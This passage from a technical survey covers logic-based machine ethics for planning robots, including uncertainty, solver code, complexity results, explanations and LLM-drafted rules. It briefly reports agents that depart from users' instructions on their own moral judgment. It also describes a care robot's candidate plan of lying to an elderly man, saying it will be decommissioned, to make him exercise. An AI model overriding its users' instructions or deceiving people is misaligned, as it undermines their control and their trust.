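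The example shows that intention is information that no history of actions contains. It is less clear that intention should change the verdict on the plan. Hitting the dog was the better choice for both systems, and the second system's bad motives are hardly a reason to want it to hit the person instead. A checker can permit the plan and still report the intention as a reason to take that system off the road.

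When a planning program has an explicit goal, the checker can at least read that goal. With a system that reveals only its actions, the checker would have to ask what it intends and trust the answer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify whether such a system complies with double effect.

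## Judging a plan when the agent does not know the facts

Suppose the fire starts on a Sunday, when the robot can't tell whether any employees are at work. If they are, putting out the fire first will injure them. If they aren't, evacuating the building first only gives the fire time to do damage.

### Knowledge and looking

The situation calculus represents ignorance by allowing several initial situations. S₀ is still the actual one, and the others are ways in which things might have begun, for all the agent knows. Robert Moore introduced a relation K(s′, s), which holds if an agent in situation s considers s′ possible, and Scherl and Levesque later combined it with Reiter's solution to the frame problem. Belle (2020), in *Logic, Probability and Action*, defines knowledge as truth in every situation that the agent considers possible:

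Knows(φ, s) ≝ (∀s′). K(s′, s) → φ[s′]

The definition of Oblg(φ, s) has the same form, with O in place of K.

Suppose people are inside the building in S₀, and let E₀ be an initial situation that differs only in that the building is empty. The robot considers both situations possible. The fire is burning in both, so the robot knows there is a fire. Inside is true in S₀ and false in E₀, so the robot doesn't know whether anyone is inside.

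As *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* explains, constraints on K in the initial situations ensure that whatever the agent knows is true, and that it knows what it does and doesn't know. These properties survive any sequence of actions. The robot can therefore be ignorant but not mistaken. If a register wrongly shows that everybody has gone home, the theory can't treat this as knowledge.

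A sensing action removes possibilities. Let look be the action of checking whether anybody is inside, and let SF(a, s) mean that action a gives a positive result in s:

SF(look, s) ↔ Inside(s)

For actions that sense nothing, SF is always true. The successor state axiom for K is then:

K(s*, do(a, s)) ↔ (∃s′). K(s′, s) ∧ s* = do(a, s′) ∧ Poss(a, s′) ∧ (SF(a, s′) ↔ SF(a, s))

After an action, the agent replaces each situation it considered possible with the result of doing the action there. It rules out any situation where the action was impossible or would have given a different reading than the one the agent got. If the robot looks in S₀, it sees people. Looking in E₀ would have shown an empty building, so the robot does not consider do(look, E₀) possible, and it now knows that people are inside.

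The condition Poss(a, s′) also carries information. In our original theory, evac was possible only if somebody was inside. A robot that performed it would learn that the building had been occupied, but couldn't know beforehand that [evac, extg] was executable. We therefore make evac always possible, and can think of it as opening the exits and sounding a siren. After evac, Inside is false whichever initial situation was actual. The robot then knows that the building is empty, but not whether anybody had been there.

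### A car at a fork

Pagnucco and colleagues build their approach to machine ethics on this account of knowledge. In their driving example, an autonomous car can't stop in time for a pedestrian ahead. It can continue straight, which will kill the pedestrian, or swerve left into a side fork, where two other pedestrians are crossing. The car doesn't know about those two, but it has an action that senses what is on the left.

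Suppose the car doesn't know whether the fork is empty or has two people on it, and goodness counts each death as −1. Swerving then scores 0 or −2, and going straight scores −1. Without sensing, the car doesn't know which is better. If two people are on the fork, sensing eliminates the situations in which it is empty, so the car knows that it should go straight. If the fork is empty, the car knows after sensing that it should swerve.

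Pagnucco and colleagues propose two consequentialist tests. The first is based only on the final outcome and requires a plan to be executable, reach the goal and be morally no less desirable than the alternatives. The second takes into account all the action sequences that lead to the goal. Their deontological test requires the agent to act according to its known duty, and they combine it with the consequentialist tests so that dutiful actions take priority. They also apply the approach to social robots and provide a way to implement it.

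### The fire on a Sunday

With the same penalties as before (10 for injury, 3 for damage and 4 for a burning fire), the robot's main options have these scores, where p is the probability that people are inside:

| Plan | People inside | Building empty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [extg] | −10 | 0 | −10p |
| [evac, extg] | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| look, then the best continuation | −13 | −3 | −3 − 10p |

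The plan [evac, extg] is best if people are inside, and [extg] is best if they aren't. The robot doesn't know which plan is best, so a version of utilitarianism that required this knowledge would permit no plan. The robot can still rule some plans out. For example, [evac] scores −7 in either case, so the robot knows it is worse than [evac, extg].

This difficulty does not affect every principle. The selection rules of Limarga and colleagues take the initial situation as an input, so we can apply a rule once to S₀ and once to E₀. If injury is the only listed harm, then when people are inside, No New Harm permits the plans that begin with evac, and when the building is empty, it permits every plan. The robot therefore knows that [evac, extg] is permissible under No New Harm, even though it doesn't know which plan is best.

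### Worst case or average

A worst-case rule ranks plans by their lowest possible score. It selects [evac, extg], whose worst score is −3, over [extg], whose worst score is −10. The rule needs no probabilities, so it can be used when nobody can supply them. But it gives a one-in-a-million possibility as much weight as an even chance, so the result depends on which remote possibilities the modeller includes in K.

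Kolker and colleagues report that most existing approaches to machine ethics either assume that the outcomes of actions are certain or maximize expected utility. The plan [evac, extg] has the higher expected value when −3 > −10p, that is, when p is above 0.3.

The threshold of 0.3 is the ratio of the penalty for damage to the penalty for injury. When the robot knew that people were inside, this ratio made no difference as long as injury was worse than damage, but it matters when the robot does not know. If an injury counts 1,000 and damage 3, the robot should evacuate the building whenever p is above 0.003. If safety has strict priority over property, it should evacuate at any probability above zero. People who had agreed only that injuries are worse than damage would therefore also have to agree on a number for how much worse.

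The probability may also be vague. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* accepts verbal estimates as well as exact ones, using a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. On this scale, "probably not" means about 30%, give or take 10 percentage points. If a caretaker tells the robot that there is probably nobody inside, p is between 0.2 and 0.4, and expected value favours [extg] at one end of this range and [evac, extg] at the other. A cautious rule would score each plan by its lowest expected value in the range. Under this rule, [extg] scores −4 and the robot should evacuate first.

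### The price of looking

Looking first is a mistake here because the fire burns while the robot looks. By the time it has an answer, the building is damaged and anybody inside is injured. The best it can do then is put out the fire, which scores −13 or −3. This is never better than [evac, extg] and always 3 worse than [extg].

If looking took no time, the robot could look and then choose the best plan for the situation it found, scoring −3 or 0. Its expected score would be −3p, which is higher than that of either plan without looking unless p is 0 or 1. The gain is greatest at p = 0.3, where looking raises the expected score from −3 to −0.9. Looking is therefore worth at most 2.1 points, less than the penalty for damage.

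Until now a plan has been a fixed sequence of actions, but an agent looks so that it can act differently depending on the result. The candidates must therefore include conditional plans, such as "look; if people are inside, evac and then extg; otherwise extg", which GOLOG can express. When it reaches the "if", the agent must also know whether the condition is true.

### Permissible given the facts, permissible given what the robot knows

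A plan can be permissible given the facts but impermissible given what the agent knows. Suppose that p is 0.9 and the robot puts out the fire first, but the building turns out to be empty. The robot's plan was the best possible one given the facts, but it was impermissible by the expected-value rule because, given what the robot knew, the plan carried a large risk of injuring people in order to avoid some damage.

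The robot should not aim for what is permissible given the facts, using its knowledge only to estimate what that is. In a variant of the fire example that shows why, the robot has water and foam. One will put out the fire cleanly (score 0) and the other will make it flare up and injure somebody (score −10), but the robot doesn't know which is which. It also has a fire blanket, which will certainly work but allows some damage (score −3).

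Whatever the facts are, utilitarianism forbids the blanket, because either the water or the foam would be better. But if water and foam are equally likely to be the right choice, each has an expected score of −5, so the robot should use the blanket, even though it knows that this is impermissible given the facts.

A plan checker that runs before the robot acts should therefore judge plans by what the robot knows. An investigator after the fire may want to judge the plan both by what the robot knew and by the actual facts. If the plan was reasonable given what the robot knew but ended badly, the robot needs better sensors rather than a better principle.

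### Acts that might be violations

Prohibitions raise the same question. The safety code forbids releasing carbon dioxide while anybody is inside. If the robot doesn't know whether anybody is, we could forbid action a only when the robot knows that it would be a violation:

Knows(Forbidden(a), s)

Or we could forbid it unless the robot knows that it wouldn't be:

¬Knows(¬Forbidden(a), s)

If the code forbids only known violations, the robot is permitted to release the gas on Sunday. It could also comply with the code forever by never checking whether a building is occupied. The "known duty" of Pagnucco and colleagues has this weakness if it covers only duties that the agent knows apply. Such a test needs a separate duty to check the facts, at least where checking is easy.

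If possible violations are also forbidden, [extg] fails, while [evac, extg] passes because the robot knows that nobody is inside by the time it releases the gas. This rule is clearly better for a lethal gas, but it is far too strict as a general policy, because almost any action has some chance of breaking some rule. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* attributes this objection to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The usual alternative is to forbid an action only if the probability of a violation exceeds a limit. But there is no agreed limit, and if it rises with the benefits of the action, the prohibition starts to turn into a form of utilitarianism.

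The limit on the chance of a violation also has to apply to whole plans. Suppose the limit is 2% and a robot performs 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation. Each action is within the limit, but the chance of at least one violation is about 63%.

### Hypothetical retrospection

Hansson proposes imagining every major way a decision could turn out and asking, from the point of view of each outcome, whether the decision was a mistake given what one knew when making it. In his example, somebody can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they lose the toss, they get nothing, but they can still defend their choice because they had a good chance of something much better. Somebody who took the apple has no such defence for passing up that chance.

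*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* turns hypothetical retrospection into a program. Each possible outcome of an action provides an argument that the action was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats this argument if it avoids a violation that occurs in the first outcome and the first action was more likely to lead to that violation. For utilitarianism, the other outcome must have more utility and the other action must have had more expected utility. The program chooses the action most likely to produce an outcome whose argument is undefeated.

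In the fire with p = 0.5, the expected scores are −5 for [extg] and −3 for [evac, extg]. If the robot puts out the fire first and people get hurt, evacuating first would have been better, and this was foreseeable, so the argument for [extg] fails. If the robot evacuates an empty building, [extg] would have been better, but this wasn't foreseeable, so the argument for [evac, extg] stands.

When utilitarianism is the only theory and utility is measured on a single scale, the procedure always gives the same verdict as expected value, except in ties. Nothing can defeat a plan with the highest expected utility, because no other plan was foreseeably better. Any plan with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome worse than some outcome of the best plan, so at least one of its arguments fails. In this case, the procedure only adds an explanation of the verdict.

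The program gives new verdicts when it combines several theories. In the paper's test case, a library system can recommend a book to a student using data on what other students have borrowed. The student's chance of passing a test is 54% with the recommendation and 30% without it, so utilitarianism favours recommending the book. If the program also considers a ban on misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book contains a violation that the system could have avoided, so recommending it has an acceptability of 0. Not recommending it is indefensible only when the student fails, which has a probability of 70%, so that option has an acceptability of 0.3. The program therefore chooses not to recommend the book.

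The stakes do not affect this comparison. If the student's life depended on the book, the numbers would still be 0.3 and 0. A plan that is certain to break a minor rule therefore ranks below any alternative that has some chance of turning out well.

In 2025 Kolker and colleagues extended the method from single actions to policies, which specify what to do in each state at each time. Their main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, Hal has a 16% chance of surviving the two hours until his next delivery if he waits and a 75% chance if he steals, but stealing also gives Carla a 25% chance of dying. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

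A ban on stealing can rank above utilitarianism, below it or level with it. If they are level, the ban defeats every outcome of stealing, which gives stealing a "non-acceptability" of 1. Utilitarianism defeats waiting only in the outcomes where Hal dies, which gives waiting a non-acceptability of 0.84. Because waiting has the lower value, Hal should wait, though he will probably die. Again, this result does not depend on how bad a death is.

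Kolker and colleagues get a different result in their experiments. They divide time into ten-minute steps, give Hal a 60% chance of dying at each step if he has no insulin, and treat Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as separate theories. When the two theories rank equally, the best policy is to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the ban raises this to 0.237, but stealing is still best, probably because Hal often dies before he reaches the insulin and so never breaks the ban. If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal has to wait, because no risk to her is acceptable.

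Both versions of the method judge each history only from its endpoint, so they can again miss a harm that heals before then. Hansson also considers points of view from earlier in the history.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) deals with conflicting obligations while the agent is carrying out its task. It defines five kinds of agent, from an amoral one to utilitarian, deontic and mixed ones, which can depart from the user's instructions by repairing their plans as they go. The different kinds behaved very differently in a small search-and-rescue simulation. Repairing the plan during execution would suit the example of the fire on a Sunday, because if the robot found somebody while heading to the fire, it could switch to evacuating the building.

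### Adding degrees of belief

The relation K only separates what is possible from what isn't. To apply the expected-value rule or a limit on risk, the theory also needs probabilities. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, show how to add them. A new fluent, weight(s′, s), gives the weight that the agent in s attaches to s′, and it is zero if the agent considers s′ impossible. The degree of belief in φ is the share of the total weight that belongs to situations where φ is true:

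Bel(φ, s) ≝ Σ{weight(s′, s) : φ[s′]} / Σ weight(s′, s)

The modeller must also supply a function likelihood(a, s) for each action, which describes how reliable the sensors and motors are. When the agent performs a possible action whose identity it can observe, the weights change by multiplication:

weight(do(a, s′), do(a, s)) = weight(s′, s) × likelihood(a, s′)

Suppose that the robot has a microphone that picks up voices with probability 0.9 if people are inside and, because of the noise of the fire, 0.2 if the building is empty. Listening takes no time. At first the robot believes to degree 0.25 that people are inside, so [extg] has the higher expected value. If it hears voices, the weights become 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Its degree of belief is now 0.225/0.375 = 0.6, and it should evacuate first. If it hears nothing, its degree of belief falls to 0.04.

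Scherl and Levesque assumed that the agent always knows which action it has performed. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) makes the same assumption, but allows that the agent may not observe the action's effects. The assumption fails when the agent's motors are unreliable. Bacchus and colleagues treat an unreliable action as a choice among several exact actions. The agent doesn't control the choice and can't tell the actions apart. For example, trying to put out the fire would be either an action that succeeds or one that fails. The modeller has to specify which actions are indistinguishable, and a single plan then leads to many possible histories.

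Bacchus and colleagues need second-order logic for the sums in the definition of Bel. They consider only discrete probabilities, although Belle describes later work that covers continuous ones. With logic, the modeller doesn't have to give exact initial probabilities. An axiom such as 0.2 ≤ Bel(Inside, S₀) ≤ 0.4 would express the caretaker's "probably not", and the theory would entail only what is true for every value in that range.

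The modeller has to describe the sensors carefully, because a fact can be true without being observed. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot can detect a book in a room only if the light is on, and at first it considers all four combinations of book and light equally likely. Given only that there is a book, the probability that the light is on is 1/2, but if the robot has seen the book, the light must be on. Similarly, a microphone that smoke can disable may detect nothing in a building full of people. A robot that treated this as evidence that the building was empty would put out the fire first.

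## Running the check and what it costs

To check a plan, we have to find out what it brings about and, for most principles, compare it with the alternatives. We can check whether [evac, extg] ends in injury with a few lines of substitution, but to show that no other plan would have ended better, we may have to search everything the robot could do.

### Working backwards from the end of a plan

Regression rewrites a question about the end of a plan as a question about the start. A successor state axiom gives the conditions before an action under which a fluent is true after it. Replacing the fluent with those conditions removes the last action from the question. We repeat this until the question is only about the initial situation, S₀.

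Suppose we want to know whether anybody is injured after [evac, extg]:

Injured(do(extg, do(evac, S₀)))

Let s₁ stand for do(evac, S₀). The axiom for Injured turns the question into:

(Inside(s₁) ∧ Fire(s₁) ∧ extg ≠ evac) ∨ Injured(s₁)

The two actions are different, so extg ≠ evac is true and we can drop it. By the axiom for Inside, Inside(s₁) becomes Inside(S₀) ∧ evac ≠ evac. This is false, and so is everything in the brackets. That leaves Injured(s₁), which becomes:

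(Inside(S₀) ∧ Fire(S₀) ∧ evac ≠ evac) ∨ Injured(S₀)

The bracketed expressions are false again, so only Injured(S₀) remains. The employees are injured at the end if and only if they were injured at the start, and they weren't.

For [extg, evac], the same steps give (Inside(S₀) ∧ Fire(S₀)) ∨ Injured(S₀), which is true. This formula also describes when the plan ends in injury. A robot that doesn't know whether anybody is inside can regress the question once and evaluate the result in each initial situation it considers possible.

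Reiter proved in 1991 that the full theory entails the original sentence exactly when the initial facts and the unique names axioms entail the regressed one. We can check preconditions and prohibitions the same way, one step of the plan at a time.

Regression may turn one fluent into several at each step, so the formula can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. If we know all the initial facts, it is easier to simulate the plan forwards and update the five fluents after each action. Regression also needs a particular plan to work on, but the condition for utilitarianism begins "for every candidate s′", and the variable s′ has no last action to remove.

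### Searching with a solver

Pagnucco and colleagues use answer set programming for the search, as does *Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus*. Their encoding has three parts: what the agent initially knows, the precondition and successor state axioms, and the goal with a goodness function.

For the burning building, with complete knowledge, no goal and a horizon of three steps, a program for the solver clingo could look like this:

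```
#const h = 3.
time(0..h-1).
action(evac; extg; call; wait).
holds(inside,0).  holds(fire,0).

1 { does(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- time(T).
:- does(evac,T), not holds(inside,T).
:- does(extg,T), not holds(fire,T).
:- does(call,T), holds(called,T).

holds(inside,T+1)  :- time(T), holds(inside,T), not does(evac,T).
holds(fire,T+1)    :- time(T), holds(fire,T), not does(extg,T).
holds(called,T+1)  :- does(call,T).
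holds(injured,T+1) :- time(T), holds(inside,T), holds(fire,T),
                      not does(evac,T).
holds(damaged,T+1) :- time(T), holds(fire,T), not does(extg,T).
holds(F,T+1) :- time(T), holds(F,T), F != inside, F != fire.

#minimize { 10,injured : holds(injured,h);
            3,damaged : holds(damaged,h);
            4,fire : holds(fire,h) }.
```

holds(F,T) means fluent F is true after T steps, and does(A,T) means the robot performs action A next. The line with the braces makes the solver choose exactly one action at each step, and the three lines below it exclude impossible actions. An answer set is one complete solution containing a single history, so the number of steps identifies a situation within it.

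In answer set programming, a fact is true only if some rule supports it. This supplies the "only if" half of each successor state axiom, but it also makes every omitted fact false. If the modeller forgets to write holds(inside,0), the solver treats the building as empty and recommends putting out the fire first.

Without the last statement, the program has 34 answer sets, one for each executable three-step plan. With it, the solver looks for the lowest total penalty, which is 3. Four plans achieve this. They all begin with evac and contain extg, and the remaining step is either call or wait. (The labels in the last statement are necessary because the solver counts identical entries only once. If injury and damage had equal penalties and no labels, a plan with both would pay for only one.)

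To judge a plan, we can add its actions as facts and read off the penalty. We then remove those facts and ask for a plan with a lower penalty. If the solver finds none, utilitarianism permits the original plan, at least among plans of three steps. If it finds one, that plan proves the original was not the best.

We can also use clingo to find which facts are true in every answer set. Injury at step 3 is not one of them, so some plan avoids the injury, and it is not excused under No New Harm.

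### How hard the check can get

Lindner and colleagues worked out the worst-case difficulty of each check for finite planning problems, in which a state consists of finitely many variables with finitely many values:

| Principle | What the check has to search | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | The actions in the plan | Polynomial |
| Do-no-harm | Ways of leaving out actions | co-NP-complete |
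| Do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | Ways of deleting harmful effects | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | Everything the agent could bring about | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is polynomial if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The deontological check only has to look up the value of each action in the plan.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For do-no-harm, such a proof is a set of actions whose omission would have avoided the harm. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist for either class.

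There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to leave actions out of a 20-action plan. If simulating each variant takes a millisecond, trying them all takes about 17 minutes, or about 35 years for a 40-action plan. A good solver can often avoid most of this work, but the proof by Lindner and colleagues implies that no shortcut is likely to work for every plan.

In the proof, a harm is present at the start. Each of the plan's first actions makes one variable of a logical formula true. A later action removes the harm if the formula is true, and the last action brings the harm back. The agent could have avoided the harm only by leaving out both the last action and the right selection of the first ones. Finding that selection amounts to finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard hard problem.

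For utilitarianism, they show that a fast permissibility check could also quickly determine whether a planning problem has a solution. They take any planning problem and add two facts that are false at the start and worth 1 each, while everything else is worth 0. An action a₁, which is always possible, makes the first fact true. Another action, a₂, makes the second fact true, but is possible only once the agent has reached the goal of the original problem. The plan [a₁] scores 1, and a better plan would have to score 2, which requires a₂. Utilitarianism therefore forbids [a₁] exactly when the original problem has a solution.

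The plan in this proof is only one action long, so all the difficulty comes from the alternatives. Limarga and colleagues avoid this difficulty by taking the set of candidate plans as given, but someone still has to produce that set. The difficulty returns if we judge whether a harm is avoidable against everything the robot could do.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* uses a simpler definition of causing harm, under which a plan causes a harm if the harm is true at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. One pass through the plan is then enough to check do-no-harm. But the formalism has no events, so the modeller has to write the man's death directly into the action of pulling the lever. If the tram killed him a moment later as a separate event, this test would not count his death as caused by the bystander.

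### When no algorithm is enough

These results don't apply to the full situation calculus, which allows infinitely many objects and quantities that grow without limit. There, comparing a plan with its alternatives can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm always gives the right answer.

A robot with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero can simulate any computer program, given suitable preconditions on its actions. If the robot gains a unit of goodness when the program halts, a plan without that unit is best only if the program never halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

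Even a question about one plan can be undecidable. Regression reduces it to a question about the initial situation, S₀, but if the initial facts can be any first-order sentences, no algorithm can always decide what follows from them.

The simplest restriction is to allow only a finite list of objects and finitely many values for each fluent. The theory then has finitely many states, as in the fire example, and a program can search them all. But the resulting problem can be very large. With 100 objects, a fluent with three arguments besides the situation becomes a million separate facts.

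A fixed horizon also makes the comparison decidable if there are finitely many actions and we can evaluate each plan. The domain can still include counters, because a counter can rise only by a limited amount in a fixed number of steps. The verdict then applies only to plans within the horizon.

A third option is to limit how many objects the fluents can be true of in any one situation, while allowing infinitely many objects overall. Giuseppe De Giacomo, Yves Lespérance and Fabio Patrizi proved that a large class of questions about what can happen over time is decidable for such theories. This option suits the harm-based rules better than utilitarianism, because checking those rules only involves determining whether some reachable situation avoids a harm, which needs no arithmetic.

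### Explaining the verdict

The system in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles* explains a verdict by representing each principle as a logical formula and computing the smallest sets of facts that make the formula true or false. For example, if a plan has three actions and the last two are bad in themselves, either of them is a sufficient reason to reject the plan under the deontological principle. But removing only one would leave the plan impermissible, so the system can also report that both must be removed.

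People often want to know why a robot chose one plan rather than another. In an example from *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020), a care robot is meant to get an elderly man called Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned if he doesn't stay healthy. When a moderator asks about begging instead of lying, the system adds this suggestion as a constraint on the planning problem and runs the planner again. It then reports that the original plan is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the new one is permissible because begging is not.

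The later system also tries to make the new plan satisfy a principle that the user chooses. For the deontological principle, it deletes all bad actions from the planning problem. For utilitarianism, it goes through the possible sets of facts from best to worst until it finds one that the planner can reach. This could take a very long time, since 30 facts have more than a billion subsets. If no plan satisfies both the suggestion and the principle, the system drops the principle and explains why the suggested plan would violate it.

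The same researchers tested the explanations on 300 people recruited online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever in the trolley problem, with an explanation based on one of three principles. Half of the six versions of the explanation also discussed the alternative. Participants then predicted the robot's verdict on pushing the man off the footbridge.

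Their predictions depended on the principle behind the explanation. People who read the utilitarian explanation, for example, thought the robot was more likely to permit the push. Explanations that discussed the alternative had no statistically significant advantage.

This is good evidence that people noticed which principle the robot was using, but the task was easy. The deontological explanation was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, so participants had to decide for themselves whether pushing somebody is. The study also didn't test whether an explanation helps people find a mistake in the robot's axioms, which would be more useful to a modeller.

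### Rules drafted by a language model

All these methods need someone to write the moral rules. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype that uses a large language model for part of this work. The user uploads a planning problem in PDDL, a standard language for planning programs, and names principles such as privacy or beneficence. The model then drafts rules for that problem in English, with a justification for each.

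The user can edit the rules and rate the importance of their good and bad features from 1 to 5. The model then translates the rules into code, which the user reviews. Another program turns the code into action costs for Fast Downward, an ordinary planner. The user then sees the resulting plan next to the one the planner produces without the rules. The built-in examples cover autonomous vehicles, care for the elderly, and firefighting and rescue.

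*Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested the underlying method on nine scenarios in these three areas. The generated rules had an average similarity of 0.82 on Sentence-BERT, which measures how close sentences are in meaning. Code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". Zhong and colleagues call these results "not exceptional" but promising. They report no user study.

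The similarity score is weak evidence that the rules are right. "Put out the fire before evacuating" and "Evacuate before putting out the fire" contain nearly the same words, and such measures can rate them as close even though one order gets people hurt. Code that runs may also fail to express the rule it came from. The user therefore has to catch the errors in review, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the intended users probably lack the technical knowledge this requires.

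Assigning costs to actions also doesn't prohibit any of them. As with ranking broken duties, the lowest-cost plan may still break a rule, so deciding whether a plan is permissible requires a cost limit or a separate test for prohibited actions.

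## Testing the encoding against general properties

With the original penalties, Utilitarianism and Hedonism permit the same three of the robot's fifteen plans. Harm Avoidance also permits these three if injury and fire are the harmful sentences. If a modeller had written Hedonism's formula and labelled it "utilitarianism", the burning building example would not have exposed the mistake. A formula can give the expected answer in every example tried so far and still not express the principle a philosopher had in mind.

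Limarga and colleagues observe that most earlier work in machine ethics relied on intuition to justify its formulas. They propose stating general properties that a moral principle should have, then proving whether its formula has them for every set of candidates. They call a principle well-defined "if and only if it satisfies all the distinguishing properties". Eight of their fifteen properties come from ethics and seven from the theory of choice.

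### Properties from ethics

Let P(Π) be the set of plans that the rule under test permits when the candidates are Π. Let new(π) be the facts that are true when plan π ends but were false at the start, and old(π) the facts that are true at both times.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | Candidates that end in the same state get the same verdict |
| Maximal Welfare | No candidate scores higher than a permitted plan |
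| Aggregationism | If the rule permits a plan, it permits every candidate that scores at least as high |
| Independence | A permitted plan stays permitted in any other set of candidates that contains it |
| Beneficence | Every permitted plan ends in a better state than the initial one |
| Positive Responsibility | Candidates with the same new facts get the same verdict |
| Negative Responsibility | Candidates with the same old facts get the same verdict |
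| Harmlessness | If the rule permits a plan, it permits every candidate whose harms are all among that plan's harms |

For example, Positive Responsibility requires that, for all candidates π and π′:

π ∈ P(Π) ∧ new(π) = new(π′) → π′ ∈ P(Π)

Consequential Equivalence has the same form, with state in place of new. Limarga and colleagues regard it as the hallmark of consequentialism, and they associate the other properties with particular principles, such as Independence and Beneficence with Hedonism. Utilitarianism fails Independence because the best plan in one set need not be the best in another. They compare this to the richest person in Timbuktu, who need not be the richest in the world.

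### Properties from the theory of choice

The theory of choice studies how choices from different sets of options should be consistent with each other. In *A Semantic Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Lindström used it to study inferences that allow exceptions. In his framework, a selection function picks out the most preferred states, and a conclusion follows if it is true in all of them. Limarga and colleagues take seven conditions from this work and apply them to plans.

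| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Consistency Preservation | If Π ≠ ∅, then P(Π) ≠ ∅ |
| Iteration | P(P(Π)) = P(Π) |
| Cut | If P(Π) ⊆ Π′ ⊆ Π, then P(Π) ⊆ P(Π′) |
| Aizerman | If P(Π) ⊆ Π′ ⊆ Π, then P(Π′) ⊆ P(Π) |
| Chernoff | If Π′ ⊆ Π, then P(Π) ∩ Π′ ⊆ P(Π′) |
| Sen | If P(Π) ∩ P(Π′) ≠ ∅, then P(Π ∩ Π′) ⊆ P(Π) ∩ P(Π′) |
| Arrow | If Π′ ⊆ Π and P(Π) ∩ Π′ ≠ ∅, then P(Π) ∩ Π′ = P(Π′) |

Under the Cut property, removing forbidden plans from the candidates never makes a permitted plan forbidden, and under Aizerman it never makes a forbidden plan permitted. Under Chernoff, a permitted plan stays permitted whichever other plans we remove. Under Arrow, removing plans does not change the verdict on any remaining plan, as long as at least one permitted plan remains.

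Chernoff is useful when a planning program has found only some of the executable plans. If a rule satisfies Chernoff and forbids one of the plans found so far when it compares them, it would also forbid that plan when comparing all the executable plans. The checker can therefore treat a rejection as final, but it may have to withdraw an approval if the search finds more plans.

### The results

Limarga and colleagues report these results for their five selection rules:

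| Property | No New Harm | Remove Harm | Harm Avoidance | Utilitarianism | Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Arrow | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sen | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Chernoff | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cut | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iteration | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Harmlessness | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Aizerman | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Aggregationism | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
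| Maximal Welfare | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Consistency Preservation | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Beneficence | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Independence | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Positive Responsibility | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Negative Responsibility | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

For Hedonism, the theorem behind this table lists only the four properties from ethics and omits the six from the theory of choice. They are easy to derive. Let G be the set of all plans that end in a better state than the initial one. Then Hedonism(Π) = Π ∩ G, and for any Π′ ⊆ Π:

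Hedonism(Π) ∩ Π′ = Π ∩ G ∩ Π′ = Π′ ∩ G = Hedonism(Π′)

This is Arrow's condition. It implies Chernoff and Sen, Chernoff implies Cut, and Cut implies Iteration. Aizerman holds because Π′ ∩ G is a subset of Π ∩ G. So the table is right and the theorem's list is incomplete.

These implications also make some of the table's fifteen rows redundant. All five rules satisfy Arrow's condition, so they must also satisfy Iteration, Cut, Chernoff and Sen. Of the seven conditions from the theory of choice, only Consistency Preservation and Aizerman distinguish between the rules.

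Harm Avoidance fails both kinds of responsibility, although it permits exactly the plans that No New Harm and Remove Harm both permit. Limarga and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive. It happens because No New Harm depends only on the new facts and Remove Harm only on the old ones, while a rule that combines them depends on both. The new and old facts together make up the final state, so the combined rule still satisfies Consequential Equivalence.

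### Two proofs

To prove that Utilitarianism satisfies Arrow's condition, suppose that Π′ is part of Π and contains a plan π* that Utilitarianism permits from Π. Let m be the score of π*. No plan in Π scores higher than m, so no plan in Π′ does either, and since π* is in Π′, the highest score in Π′ is also m. Utilitarianism therefore permits from Π′ exactly the plans in Π′ that score m. These are also the plans in Π′ that it permits from Π, as Arrow's condition requires.

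The harm-based rules violate Aizerman because removing one forbidden plan can make another permissible, as this counterexample shows. Let A and B be harms that are absent at the start. Plan π₁ ends with A alone and plan π₂ with B alone. No New Harm permits neither, because each avoids the harm that the other contains. If π₂ is removed, every remaining candidate ends with A, so the rule excuses A and permits π₁.

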